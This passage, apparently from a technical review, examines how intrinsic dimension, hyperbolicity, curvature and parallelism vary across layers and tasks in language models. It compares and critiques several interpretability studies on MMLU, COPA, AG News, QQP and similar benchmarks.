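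Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference between COPA and MMLU STEM to COPA testing reasoning and STEM testing the retrieval of facts. Two datasets are too few to support this, because they differ in many other ways. STEM has four options per question where COPA has two, and it has three times as many texts, which are on average more than four times as long. The Llama models also averaged 73.5 per cent on COPA but 41.7 per cent on STEM. STEM is not purely a test of memory either, since the paper's example question is why Mars has no strong greenhouse effect although its atmosphere is almost all carbon dioxide.

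The relation between the ID peak and the point where correct answers begin is also less regular than the COPA result suggests. In the arithmetic experiments, which used prompts such as "What is 12 plus 7?" without options, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the ID reached a low point, not a peak. These experiments used the residual stream, so the difference may come from the choice of vectors as well as the task. Joshi and colleagues treat the link between compression and decision as correlational, not causal.

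### Agreement between models is not agreement between tasks

Joshi and colleagues' statistical evidence concerns agreement between models. For each dataset, they rescaled every model's profile to relative depth and correlated the profiles of each pair of models. The correlations were high, especially between models with similar accuracy. The appendix discusses these results under the heading "Correlation between Characteristic trend in different datasets", but none of its correlations compare one dataset with another.

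The distinction matters because two models' profiles can match on every task while both change from task to task. Suppose two models have the same sharp hump on COPA and the same flat line on CoLA. Their profiles would match within each dataset, but neither model's profile would carry over from COPA to CoLA. The claim that the hump holds across tasks therefore rests on inspecting plots. Correlating each model's profiles on different datasets would test the claim directly. Ten datasets give 45 pairs per model, and the profiles already exist.

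Neither comparison tabulates the depth of the peak by dataset, so a researcher who wants to know whether the best layer for topic classification is also the peak for grammar would have to read it off the plots.

### The level of the final layer varies by task

Joshi and colleagues report the ID of the last layer's MLP output. The table below shows it for four of their models on six of the datasets.

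| Model | COPA | AG News | MMLU STEM | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18.00 | 20.99 | 18.50 | 16.98 | 20.39 | 20.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.29 | 15.10 | 15.88 | 14.82 | 13.87 | 12.56 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.41 | 14.63 | 12.70 | 11.15 | 9.71 | 9.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.67 | 20.05 | 18.22 | 19.41 | 18.55 | 19.91 |

In Llama 2 13B, the final ID is 26.29 on COPA and 12.56 on Rotten Tomatoes. Sample size can't explain this gap, because the estimates used 1,000 examples from COPA and 1,066 from Rotten Tomatoes. Random error can't explain it either, because even TwoNN would have a standard error of only about 3 per cent with 1,000 independent points. So the ID at which the hump ends does not generalise across these tasks, whether or not the hump's shape does.

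The order of the tasks by final ID also varies between models. All nine models that score above 60 per cent on COPA have a higher final ID on COPA than on Rotten Tomatoes. The other ten score between 48 and 58 per cent, and all of them except GPT-J show the opposite order. COPA may therefore have the higher final ID only once a model can do the task. However, six of the nine stronger models belong to the Llama family, so a feature of that family could explain much of the pattern.

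The answer options may also contribute to the gap. In COPA they are different events in each prompt, while in Rotten Tomatoes they are always "Negative" and "Positive", so the COPA prompts vary to the end. This can't be the whole explanation, because the options in MMLU also vary and Llama 2 13B's final ID on STEM is only 15.88.

### Four models on eight datasets

Janapati and Ji tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on eight datasets: AG News, CoLA, CommonsenseQA, MMLU, MultiNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2. They ran each model with zero, one, two, five and ten solved examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples. For most datasets the answer was a word or phrase, such as "yes" or "positive", instead of a letter.

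On AG News, all four models had a hump in all of these settings. On QQP, Janapati and Ji found no consistent hump with zero shots, with one shot or after fine-tuning, though some of the four models may still have had one. They provide plots for the other six datasets but do not describe each shape individually.

Janapati and Ji also compared the areas under the profiles. With five shots, the normalised areas for all 32 combinations of model and dataset fell within a range of 20, which they take as a sign that the four models build similarly complex representations. That range is wide for a quantity in the tens. It is consistent with models resembling one another on a given dataset, but it also allows large differences between datasets.

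Janapati and Ji suggest that language models have less regular profiles than image and protein models because they are more general. But the comparison is uneven, because Valeriani and colleagues gave their image and protein models inputs without instructions. Language models also have regular humps on plain text, so the irregularity may come from putting inputs into task prompts rather than from language itself.

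The four models' average accuracies show which profiles come from models that could do the task. The baseline is the accuracy from guessing, except for CoLA, where it is about 0.70, the accuracy from always answering "acceptable".

| Dataset | Baseline | Zero-shot | Ten shots | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.832 | 0.944 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.638 | 0.809 | 0.881 |
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.449 | 0.531 | 0.542 |
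| CoLA | 0.70 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.750 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| QNLI | 0.50 | 0.517 | 0.585 | 0.761 |
| MultiNLI | 0.33 | 0.374 | 0.431 | 0.676 |
| QQP | 0.50 or more | 0.417 | 0.519 | 0.707 |

In the zero-shot setting, the models clearly beat the baseline only on SST-2, AG News and MMLU. Most of the zero-shot profiles therefore describe models processing questions that they mostly failed to answer.

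### Why the two studies disagree

The larger study also includes the Llama models from Janapati and Ji's study and a version of Mistral 7B, so differences between the models can't explain the disagreement. The studies' measurements and prompts differ in several ways.

| | Joshi and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors behind the main claim | MLP output | Hidden state |
| Main estimator | GRIDE, 20th and 40th neighbours | TwoNN |
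| Prompts | One multiple-choice format | A template for each dataset |
| Examples per dataset | 872 to 7,600 | 5,000 |

The choice of vectors is the most likely cause. A hump in the MLP outputs need not produce one in the residual stream. Suppose three successive layers add vectors of about equal size that vary in 5, 10 and 5 directions, with no directions shared between layers. The IDs of the MLP outputs are then 5, 10 and 5, which is a hump. The residual stream, as the running sum of these outputs, varies in 5 directions, then 15, then 20, so its ID never falls. For its ID to fall, a later layer would have to cancel earlier variation, or add vectors so large that their few directions dominated the distances between points.

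Joshi and colleagues' data fit this account, since their residual-stream profiles were smoother and closer to monotonic than the MLP-output profiles for the same prompts. If they had measured only hidden states, they might have reached a conclusion closer to Janapati and Ji's. In one caption, however, they describe a sharp peak in the residual stream just before accuracy rises, which is not entirely consistent with the smoother profiles. Hidden states can have a hump, as they do on ordinary text and AG News, so measuring them makes a missing hump more likely but does not guarantee it.

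The two papers also apply different standards. Joshi and colleagues describe a characteristic trend across a wide range of models, which allows for exceptions. Janapati and Ji ask whether the shape recurs across all their models and settings. Neither paper gives a numerical criterion for a hump, such as how far the peak must rise above both ends of the profile, so researchers could disagree about whether a shallow curve qualifies.

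The estimator probably matters less. Joshi and colleagues repeated their measurements with TwoNN and two versions of maximum likelihood, and found the hump in the MLP outputs each time. Baroni and colleagues also found a mid-network peak on ordinary text using TwoNN, so that estimator does not remove the hump. In Mabrok's profile of GPT-2, TwoNN and maximum likelihood agreed closely except at layer 0, before any processing, where maximum likelihood gave inflated values.

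Estimators that agree on a clear hump can still differ in detail. Across all their experiments, Janapati and Ji found a correlation of 0.7 between TwoNN and maximum likelihood with 50 neighbours, so a linear relation accounts for only about half the variation. In four comparisons by Yin and colleagues on TriviaQA and CoQA, TwoNN gave values 7 to 24 per cent higher than maximum likelihood, though both ranked the four samples in the same order. Such differences could obscure a shallow hump but probably not a sharp one.

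Sample size mainly affects the height of the intrinsic dimension curve. In Joshi and colleagues' study, a point's 40 nearest neighbours make up 4.6 per cent of the SST-2 cloud but 0.5 per cent of the AG News cloud. GRIDE therefore measures SST-2 at a coarser scale, which makes some comparisons of height between their datasets unreliable. Janapati and Ji avoided this problem by fixing the sample size at 5,000. Unequal samples are unlikely to explain a missing hump, because they do not affect comparisons between the layers of one dataset.

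### What a shared template can hide

In Joshi and colleagues' study, every prompt ends with "Answer:" and requires a letter. Whether the model reads a film review, a news report or an exam question, it must match some text to an option and then produce that option's letter. The shared hump might come from this common procedure and not from anything that sentiment, topics and exam knowledge have in common. Better estimates of intrinsic dimension would not solve this problem.

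Joshi and colleagues address this with the Pythia experiments, where the model completes a sum or gives the final two digits of a year instead of choosing an option. They again found humps, which is some evidence that the multiple-choice format isn't the only cause. But those prompts also follow rigid templates, and the experiments used different models and measured the residual stream, so they can't show what the curves for COPA or AG News would look like in another format.

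Janapati and Ji have the reverse problem, because they took most of their templates from PromptSource, a public library of prompts, so the wording and answer format change with the dataset. If AG News has a hump and QQP doesn't, the task, the template or the set of possible answers could be responsible. The end of the template matters especially. If a template ends with the example's own text, the prompts end in many different words, which Osman and colleagues showed can change both the height and the shape of a profile.

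Two tasks can thus look more or less alike depending on whether they share a template. Running every dataset in several formats would separate the effect of the template from that of the task. If QQP still lacked a hump when the answer was a letter, the template would be a poor explanation for the missing hump. If AG News kept its hump in every format, as it did in the two tried so far, the hump would more likely reflect a property of the task or the model.

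### Does the hump appear only when a model can do the task?

In their main text, Joshi and colleagues claim that the hump in the MLP outputs appears only where accuracy rises well above the baseline. They take the hump as a sign that the model is making a genuine decision about the task. If that were right, a missing hump would mean that the model had not learned the task, which would explain the exceptions.

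The paper's examples, the Llama models on COPA and MMLU STEM, can't test this claim because a test needs models that fail at the task. Every Llama model in the paper's tables beats the baseline on both tasks. The lowest scores are 61.6 per cent on COPA, against a baseline of 50, and 31.4 per cent on STEM, against 25.

Nine of the paper's 19 models (the four GPT-2 models, three GPT-Neo models, GPT-J and Phi 1) never score more than about four percentage points above the baseline on any dataset in the tables. Yet the appendix, which uses plots that rank the models from least to most accurate, reports a hump-shaped trend in the MLP outputs in all the experiments on real-world datasets. If this is right, a model can show the hump without succeeding at the task.

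The hump's shape may still change as models improve, even if the hump is always present, which would support a weaker version of the claim. The profiles of similarly accurate models correlate well with one another, and Joshi and colleagues also report that the profiles of better models peak earlier and fall more steeply. If so, the hump's sharpness, rather than its presence, would be the feature to compare with accuracy.

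Two further results count against the stronger version. First, the ID of trained models' hidden states also has a hump on ordinary text, where there is no task to succeed or fail at. Second, on a task that requires completing a year with one later than the year in the prompt, the smaller Pythia models had clearer humps than the larger ones. The larger models' ID changed little across layers, although their accuracy rose from the first layers onwards.

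QQP offers a possible example of the reverse case, in which a model succeeds at a task without showing a hump. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on QQP to 0.707, yet Janapati and Ji found no consistent hump. They do not report the balance of the answers, which is needed to judge that accuracy. If half the question pairs meant the same thing, the baseline would be 0.50 and the fine-tuned models' average would exceed it by about 21 percentage points. Published descriptions of QQP usually put the share of pairs with different meanings at about 63 per cent. With that share, always answering "no" would score 0.63, and the margin would shrink to about 8 points. Because 0.707 is an average over four models, one or two of them could still be close to the baseline.

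Comparing results across different numbers of shots does not depend on the balance. Janapati and Ji name only zero-shot, one-shot and fine-tuning as lacking a consistent hump on QQP, which implies that the hump was more consistent with two or more shots. Average accuracy with two or more shots was between 0.485 and 0.519, well below the fine-tuned result. The hump therefore seems to have been more consistent on this dataset where the models were less accurate.

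That result concerns hidden states, whereas Joshi and colleagues' claim concerns MLP outputs, so it does not directly refute their claim. It does mean that a hump in hidden states is a poor guide to whether a model can do a task.

### Which kinds of task support the trend

The evidence for a hump in intrinsic dimension is strongest for topic classification. On AG News, the hump appeared in both the MLP outputs and the hidden states, with different estimators and two answer formats. The models could also do the task, with accuracies of up to 82 per cent in Joshi and colleagues' study. But AG News is a single dataset of English news, and its four topics are easy to tell apart by vocabulary. Sorting customer complaints or legal cases by topic might give a different profile.

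The two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, are not fully independent tests, because both contain short film-review sentences from the same source and use the same two labels. Their final-layer IDs differ by only 0.7 on average across the 19 models, and by at most 1.4 in any model. This suggests that the measurement is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the profile would carry over to product reviews or social media posts. Janapati and Ji's fine-tuned models reached 0.944 on SST-2, so their hidden-state profiles on that dataset would be a fair test of whether the hump appears on a task that models have mastered.

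Results on causal and commonsense questions are mixed. COPA has the sharpest hump that Joshi and colleagues describe, and the stronger models answer it well. COLD also has a hump, and the Llama models average 69 per cent on it, but the paper's tables give no accuracies for individual models. CommonsenseQA is less informative in the zero-shot setting, because Janapati and Ji's models scored 0.199, about what guessing among five options would give. One solved example raised this to 0.375, so the zero-shot score may reflect an unclear format rather than a lack of knowledge. The appendix also lists only A to D as possible answers. Unless this is a typo, the models could not get a question right when the answer was E.

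On knowledge questions, ID still forms a hump across layers, but a flatter one, at least for MMLU STEM. Its level can also vary widely within one kind of task. Mistral 7B's final-layer ID is 15.91 on humanities questions and 22.86 on social science questions, although the benchmark and format are the same. This gap is larger than many of those between separate tasks, and a single figure for "knowledge tasks" would hide it. The subject matter may not be the cause, because the humanities texts are on average more than four times as long and there are about 50% more of them.

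Grammatical acceptability is a weak test because hardly any model demonstrates the skill. None of Joshi and colleagues' models reaches the 70 per cent baseline on CoLA; the closest is Mistral 7B, at 69.42. Four of the smaller models score about 31 per cent, roughly what they would get by always answering "unacceptable". Five others score between 69.0 and 69.5 per cent, as if they nearly always answered "acceptable". A hump on CoLA therefore shows how the models represent the sentences in this prompt, but not how they judge grammar. Even after fine-tuning, Janapati and Ji's models averaged only 0.750.

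The evidence for a hump is weakest on tasks that compare two sentences. Joshi and colleagues did not include QQP, MultiNLI or QNLI, so the evidence comes entirely from Janapati and Ji's hidden states. Zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing on both inference datasets, at 0.374 on MultiNLI and 0.517 on QNLI. The text of their paper describes the profiles only for QQP, where three of the six settings showed no consistent hump. Having to compare two sentences may change the profile, but COPA also requires the model to relate one event to others, and its hump was sharp. Measuring the MLP outputs on QQP, in the multiple-choice format that gave a hump everywhere else, would show whether the exception comes from the task or from how Janapati and Ji measured it.

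## Curvature, tree-likeness and other measures across tasks

Two point clouds with the same intrinsic dimension (ID) can differ in how tree-like the distances between their points are, in whether the tokens of a text follow a straight path, and in whether one direction separates two categories in every situation. Any of these properties might follow the same layer-wise pattern on every task, even if the hump in ID does not. Most studies of these properties vary the model or the text and keep the task fixed. The main exception is a study of tree-likeness on four very different datasets.

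### Tree-likeness on four datasets

On a tree, exactly one path connects any two points, and their distance is the length of that path. Much of what language models process is nested in this way, such as clauses within sentences and blocks within computer programs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether the distances between hidden states resemble distances on a tree. Their measure, Gromov hyperbolicity, takes four points at a time. Four points a, b, c and d form two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances:

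s₁ = d(a,b) + d(c,d), s₂ = d(a,c) + d(b,d), s₃ = d(a,d) + d(b,c).

On a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. The hyperbolicity δ of the four points is half the gap between them:

δ = (largest sum − middle sum) / 2.

Relative hyperbolicity is δ divided by the largest distance between any two points in the cloud, which removes the effect of the vectors' overall size. Lower values mean the distances are more tree-like.

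Suppose a and b sit on twigs of length 1 at one end of a branch of length 2, and c and d sit on twigs of the same length at the other end. Then a and b are 2 apart, c and d are 2 apart, and every other pair is 4 apart. The sums are 4, 8 and 8, so δ is 0. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41. Dividing by the diagonal of 1.41 gives a relative hyperbolicity of 0.29.

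A value of 0 does not imply a hierarchy with several levels. Four points that are all equally far apart also score 0, because their distances fit a star with four equal arms. Distances between points in a high-dimensional cloud are often nearly equal, so the cloud can look tree-like without any nesting.

Yang and colleagues measured ten models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, four with 1.5 billion parameters and six with 7 or 8 billion. They used 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval), 1,267 sentences in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). At every layer, they treated the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt as a cloud of points and sampled 2,000 groups of four points from it. They left out the models' answers so that differences in answer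 length and correctness could not affect the result.

The table shows median values for Qwen2.5-7B at three depths, and for three other models at the final layer. Coder and Math are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that specialise in code and mathematics.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, before layer 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, middle layers | Qwen2.5-7B, final layer | Coder, final layer | Math, final layer | Llama 3 8B Instruct, final layer |
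|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 | 0.474 | 0.600 | 0.418 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 | 0.438 | 0.694 | 0.448 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 | 0.484 | 0.644 | 0.445 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 | 0.472 | 0.624 | 0.405 |

In all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the final layer had a lower value than the middle layers. The drop ranged from 0.29, for the Math model on HumanEval, to about 0.5 in several Llama and Coder profiles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent many competing relations between tokens, which no single tree can fit, and that the final layers compress these into what the model needs to predict the next token, but they add that their measurements can't establish this mechanism.

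The rest of the profile varied by dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA prompts started at 0.310 and ended at 0.604, while the other three datasets ended lower than they started. The order of the datasets at the final layer also differed between models. HumanEval was highest in Qwen2.5-7B and lowest in Coder. The later part of the profile therefore generalises across these datasets in shape but not in level.

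Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal on HumanEval to specialisation in code. However, the Coder model has also had instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), which by itself lowered the HumanEval value from 0.676 to 0.539. Compared with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Coder is 0.101 lower on HumanEval, 0.055 lower on WinoGrande and almost the same on the other two. This still suggests that training on code has an effect, but less than half the 0.238 that Yang and colleagues report. Training on mathematics had no such effect on mathematics problems, as the Math model's value on MATH500 was higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B.

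Prompt length could also matter, since a longer prompt gives a cloud with more points. Yang and colleagues divided the prompts into four groups by length and found that HumanEval and WinoGrande stayed above MATH500 in each group for Qwen2.5-7B.

### The reported values exceed the formula's maximum

A more serious problem is that the formula can't produce the published numbers. By the triangle inequality, the largest of the three sums is at most the other two added together, so it is at most twice the middle one, and δ is at most a quarter of the largest sum. That sum is at most twice the largest distance, so relative hyperbolicity can't exceed 0.5. Yang and colleagues use straight-line distances, which also satisfy Ptolemy's inequality relating the sides and diagonals of a four-point figure. This lowers the limit to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, which the square above reaches.

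Every median in the paper's tables is above the limit of 0.293, and the middle-layer medians are more than three times that limit. Leaving out the division by two in δ would only raise the limit to 0.586, so the calculation must have differed from the printed formula in some other way. For comparison, *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports an average relative hyperbolicity of about 0.3 for text embeddings and describes them as tree-like.

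If the published values are a fixed multiple of the correct ones, the plateau, the final drop and the order of the datasets are still correct. Otherwise, the profiles still describe some property of the distances between tokens, but there is no basis for calling the low values tree-like.

Dividing by the largest distance also makes the measure sensitive to a single unusual token. In many language models, the first token's hidden state is far longer than the others in the middle layers. The largest distance there would then be much larger than the gap between the sums, so the printed formula would give values close to 0, the opposite of the reported plateau. Yang and colleagues tried other distances, including one that gives all vectors the same length, but only to compare Qwen2.5-7B with Coder on generated code. Recomputing the layer profiles without the first token would show how much that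 token affects them.

This study varies the task, but it builds each token cloud from a single prompt. These clouds are not comparable with clouds of last-token representations, which may or may not have a hump even if the token clouds plateau.

### Curvature along a text

Curvature depends on the order of the tokens as well as their positions. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, treat the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer as a path. If x_k is the hidden state of token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

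c_k = arccos( v_k · v_(k+1) / (|v_k| |v_(k+1)|) ).

Three tokens on a straight line have a curvature of 0 degrees, and tokens at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have a curvature of 90 degrees. Unrelated vectors of equal length L in a high-dimensional space give about 120 degrees. The angle exceeds 90 degrees because the first step ends at the token where the second begins, which makes their dot product about −L². Each step has a squared length of about 2L², so the cosine of the angle between them is about −1/2.

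In GPT-2 XL, average curvature fell steadily from the early layers to a minimum near layer 23 of 48, a relative depth of 0.48. The inputs came from LAMBADA, a collection of narrative passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. Pythia 2.8B also had its minimum in the middle of the network. In a 12-layer GPT-2 that King and colleagues trained, curvature was lowest at layers 7 and 8, a slightly greater relative depth. The dip depends on training, as the hump in ID does. Pythia's curvature was high and nearly flat across layers early in training, and the minimum appeared only later.

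King and colleagues also found that curvature predicts a model's uncertainty about the next token, most strongly near the layers where the path is straightest. The correlation reaches only about 0.15, so curvature explains at most about 2 per cent of the variation in uncertainty. The correlation was consistent between LAMBADA and a second set of 5,815 sentences, each 10 to 30 tokens long, from books, newspapers and websites. To test for a causal link, they shifted individual hidden states in a middle layer. Shifts within the plane of the path's two latest steps raised uncertainty when they increased curvature, while shifts in random directions had no reliable effect.

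These experiments vary the model and the text but not the task, which is always to continue ordinary English. The curvature minimum also has no counterpart in a cloud of last-token representations, because separate prompts have no natural order. Reordering the points would change the cloud's curvature but not its ID.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing tasks. It covers natural language and tasks that a model learns from its context, including predicting the next token in sequences generated from a grid world. Middle layers straightened the path in the grid worlds too, and did so much more when the context was long. A comparison between tasks would therefore need to match context length.

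### Cross-condition generalisation and parallelism

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, measured whether a model represents a distinction along the same direction in different situations. Neither ID nor hyperbolicity measures direction. They borrowed their task and measures from research on the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory.

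In each trial, the model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf", and chooses "left" or "right". A correct choice earns $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong one earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words switch sides without warning. A model that has learned this rule can respond to one error by changing its answers for the other words too. Zeng and Wang call a session "inference present" if the model does this more often than chance. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

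They call the two sets of correct answers contexts. To see how a model represents them, they sorted the hidden states from correct trials into eight groups by context, response and reward. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the contexts apart, using three groups from each context, and tested it on the remaining two groups. Cross-condition generalisation is the classifier's accuracy on the held-out groups, averaged over all 16 ways of choosing them. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a high score means that the distinction takes a similar form in situations the classifier wasn't trained on.

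The parallelism score compares the directions directly. Zeng and Wang averaged the vectors in each group, paired the four groups from one context with the four from the other, and subtracted one average from the other in each pair. The score is the average cosine between pairs of the four difference vectors, using whichever of the 24 possible pairings of groups gives the highest value. It is 1 if all four vectors are parallel and about 0 if they are unrelated. If three pointed the same way and the fourth were at right angles to them, three of the six cosines would be 1 and three would be 0, so the score would be 0.5.

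Zeng and Wang excluded the first and last layers and divided the rest into thirds. The table shows results from a version of the two measures that compares words directly. The context scores come from just before a new word appears, and the word identity scores from just after.

| Measure | Sessions | Lower third | Middle third | Higher third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation of context | Inference present | 0.712 | 0.810 | 0.932 |
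| Generalisation of context | Inference absent | 0.688 | 0.751 | 0.847 |
| Parallelism of context | Inference present | 0.226 | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Parallelism of context | Inference absent | 0.167 | 0.373 | 0.560 |
| Generalisation of word identity | Inference present | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Parallelism of word identity | Inference present | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.959 |

The scores for context rise with depth, while generalisation of word identity is near its maximum throughout. Neither forms a hump at this resolution. The same model on the same task can thus have a flat profile for one distinction and a rising profile for another, so there may be no single best layer for a task.

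The difference between sessions with and without inference is harder to interpret because larger models showed inference much more often (the correlation with log model size was 0.83). Comparing the two kinds of session therefore partly compares large models with small ones. Zeng and Wang's significance test does not remove this effect because it shuffles sessions across models.

Zeng and Wang's training experiments are stronger evidence because they compare each model with itself. Training the models only to make these difference vectors more parallel raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. When Zeng and Wang trained one third of the layers at a time in this way, accuracy on the first trial that required inference rose by about 21 percentage points for the higher third and 17 for the middle third. The gain of 5 points for the lower third was not statistically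 significant. The larger gains in higher layers agree with the rising profile for context.

The study varies the models and the invented words but uses only one task. The hidden states it uses after a new word appears are last-token representations, since the model is about to answer. However, the points in each cloud come from a single session and share a growing history of earlier trials, whereas most comparisons between tasks use unrelated prompts. Both scores also need labels for each point, which ID does not, so the score for context can rise while the ID of the same vectors rises and then falls.

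### Intrinsic dimension along a generated answer

Sampling the points differently may be enough to turn the hump in ID into a dip. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured ID while models solved grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K. They took the hidden state at the last position each time the model generated a token, so each point is one step of an answer rather than one question. In Qwen3-8B, ID fell in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two other Qwen3 models showed the same tendency, although Gemma's profile was noisier.

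Zhang and colleagues interpret the low ID as a sign that middle layers compress words into abstract rules, whereas Cheng and colleagues interpret a high ID in the middle layers as a sign of abstraction. The two interpretations can't both hold as general rules, and ID alone isn't enough to decide between them.

The sampling could explain the dip more simply. The cloud contains at most 30 steps from each of 50 questions, or 1,500 points, and successive steps of an answer share almost all their preceding text. The estimator uses 20 neighbours, so all of a point's neighbours may come from the same answer. In layers where this happens, the ID reflects how the model moves through one solution, not how it distinguishes between problems. Yin and colleagues took one point per question and found a hump on four question-answering datasets. Cheng and colleagues found one on ordinary text in Llama 3 8B,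 a close relative of the Llama model in this study, so the choice of model is an unlikely cause.

The 30-token limit also means that most clouds probably cover only the opening of a solution, before much of the calculation. Zhang and colleagues did not measure a comparable ID profile for text without reasoning. If the same models showed the same dip while continuing a Wikipedia article for 30 tokens, reasoning would not be the cause.

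They support their interpretation with a second task, in which sequences from two separate vocabularies follow the same patterns. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" are both ABBA. In the middle layers, the similarities between sequences matched better across the two vocabularies, and a probe trained on one vocabulary recognised the patterns more accurately in the other. The first result could partly reflect length, because half of the patterns in that test had three words and half had four. The probe result doesn't have this problem, because all the patterns in that test had four words.

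But Zhang and colleagues measured ID only on GSM8K and used the other two measures only on the word patterns, so the study does not compare any one geometric profile across the two tasks. Each GSM8K point is a last-token representation, but the cloud as a whole is not comparable with one that has a single point per prompt. Taking only the first generated step from several thousand different GSM8K questions would make it comparable.

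## Experiments that change the prompt, the training or the sentences

Two datasets usually differ in wording, length, answer options and difficulty, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between their profiles comes from the task. Some experiments avoid this problem by keeping the task fixed and measuring how much the profile changes when one other thing varies, such as the number of examples in the prompt, the model's training or the structure of the sentences.

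### On exam questions, the peak keeps its layer but not its height

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured how few-shot examples and fine-tuning change the layer-wise profile on MMLU. They used 9,181 questions, with at most 200 per subject, and six Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the last token's hidden state for every question, after the layer's first normalisation step. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of these hidden states with GRIDE, using the distances to the 16th and 32nd neighbours.

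In Llama 3 8B, the ID rose from 2.5 near the input to a peak around layer 16 of 32, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak stayed at about the same layer in every setting, but its height changed.

| Setting | Peak ID | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 14 | 62.1 |
| Five-shot | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuned, zero-shot | 21 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning raised the peak by half on the same questions. Fine-tuning and five-shot prompting gave almost the same accuracy, but their peaks differed by 4.5. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) similarly reports that prompting methods with similar performance can work through different representational mechanisms. If one study found a peak of 14 on one task and another found a peak of 21 on a different task, the difference could therefore come entirely from how the models were prompted or trained.

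Doimo and colleagues repeated the measurement for Llama 3 8B on about 6,700 questions from outside MMLU, and the ID again peaked at layer 15 or 16. This is one of the few direct checks of whether a peak stays at the same depth on a new dataset. But the new dataset closely resembles MMLU. Questions in both have four answer options, and nearly four-fifths of the new questions cover science, business and similar subjects. The rest come from a school reading test.

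The peak was less evident in the Llama 2 family and absent in Llama 2 7B, the least accurate of the six models. Llama 2 7B still scored 45.9 per cent with five shots, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the missing peak does not mean that it had failed to learn the task. Yin and colleagues found a peak in the same model on four question-answering datasets. The results differ either because of the datasets or because Yin and colleagues used much wider neighbourhoods and free-form answers.

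The questions also cluster differently before and after the peak. Doimo and colleagues looked for dense clusters at each layer and scored their match with known categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, the score for the 57 subjects rose from below 0.27 with zero shots to 0.82 with five. After the peak, the score for the answer letters was about 0.25 in the fine-tuned model but stayed below 0.05 in the five-shot model. This suggests that early layers vary with a task's content and late layers with its answer format. If so, two multiple-choice tasks could look alike in the late layers even when their content differs.

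The subject clusters may come partly from the prompts. MMLU supplies five worked examples per subject, and Doimo and colleagues took their few-shot examples from these. If they followed the usual practice of giving each question the examples for its own subject, all the five-shot prompts in a subject contained the same five examples in varying order. Prompts that share most of their text would tend to cluster even if the model were insensitive to the subject. Using examples from other subjects would show how much of the 0.82 depends on the shared text.

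### Do more shots raise or lower the intrinsic dimension?

Janapati and Ji extended the range to 20 shots, using Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and QNLI. The area under the ID profile rose or fluctuated until about five to ten shots, then levelled off or fell. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU it was largest at five shots, which agrees with the result of Doimo and colleagues, who tested up to five. Joshi and colleagues, however, found that the ID of the last layer's MLP output fell as they added examples. Their plot pools all 28 models, so some models may not follow the trend.

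These results need not conflict, because an average over all layers can rise while the value at the last layer falls. Suppose a zero-shot profile has IDs of 5, 10, 14, 8 and 12 at five depths, and a five-shot profile has 5, 12, 18, 10 and 8. The normalised area rises from 8.1 to 9.3, although the final ID drops from 12 to 8. In a 32-layer model, the last layer has a weight of 1/64 in the area, so a drop of 10 in its ID would lower the area by just 0.16.

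The MMLU profiles of Doimo and colleagues resemble this invented case. More shots went with a higher ID at the peak, but this difference shrank or reversed towards the output, because the ID kept declining there when the prompt contained shots and rose again when it contained none.

Separating the average from the last layer does not fully resolve the conflict. Janapati and Ji report that five or more shots gave a higher ID than zero shots across all layers, for every model and dataset. If this includes the last layer, the ID of the hidden state rose there while the ID of the MLP output fell. Both could happen in the same model if, once the examples have made the answer format clear, the last MLP block adds much the same correction to every prompt while the hidden state still contains the variation from earlier layers.

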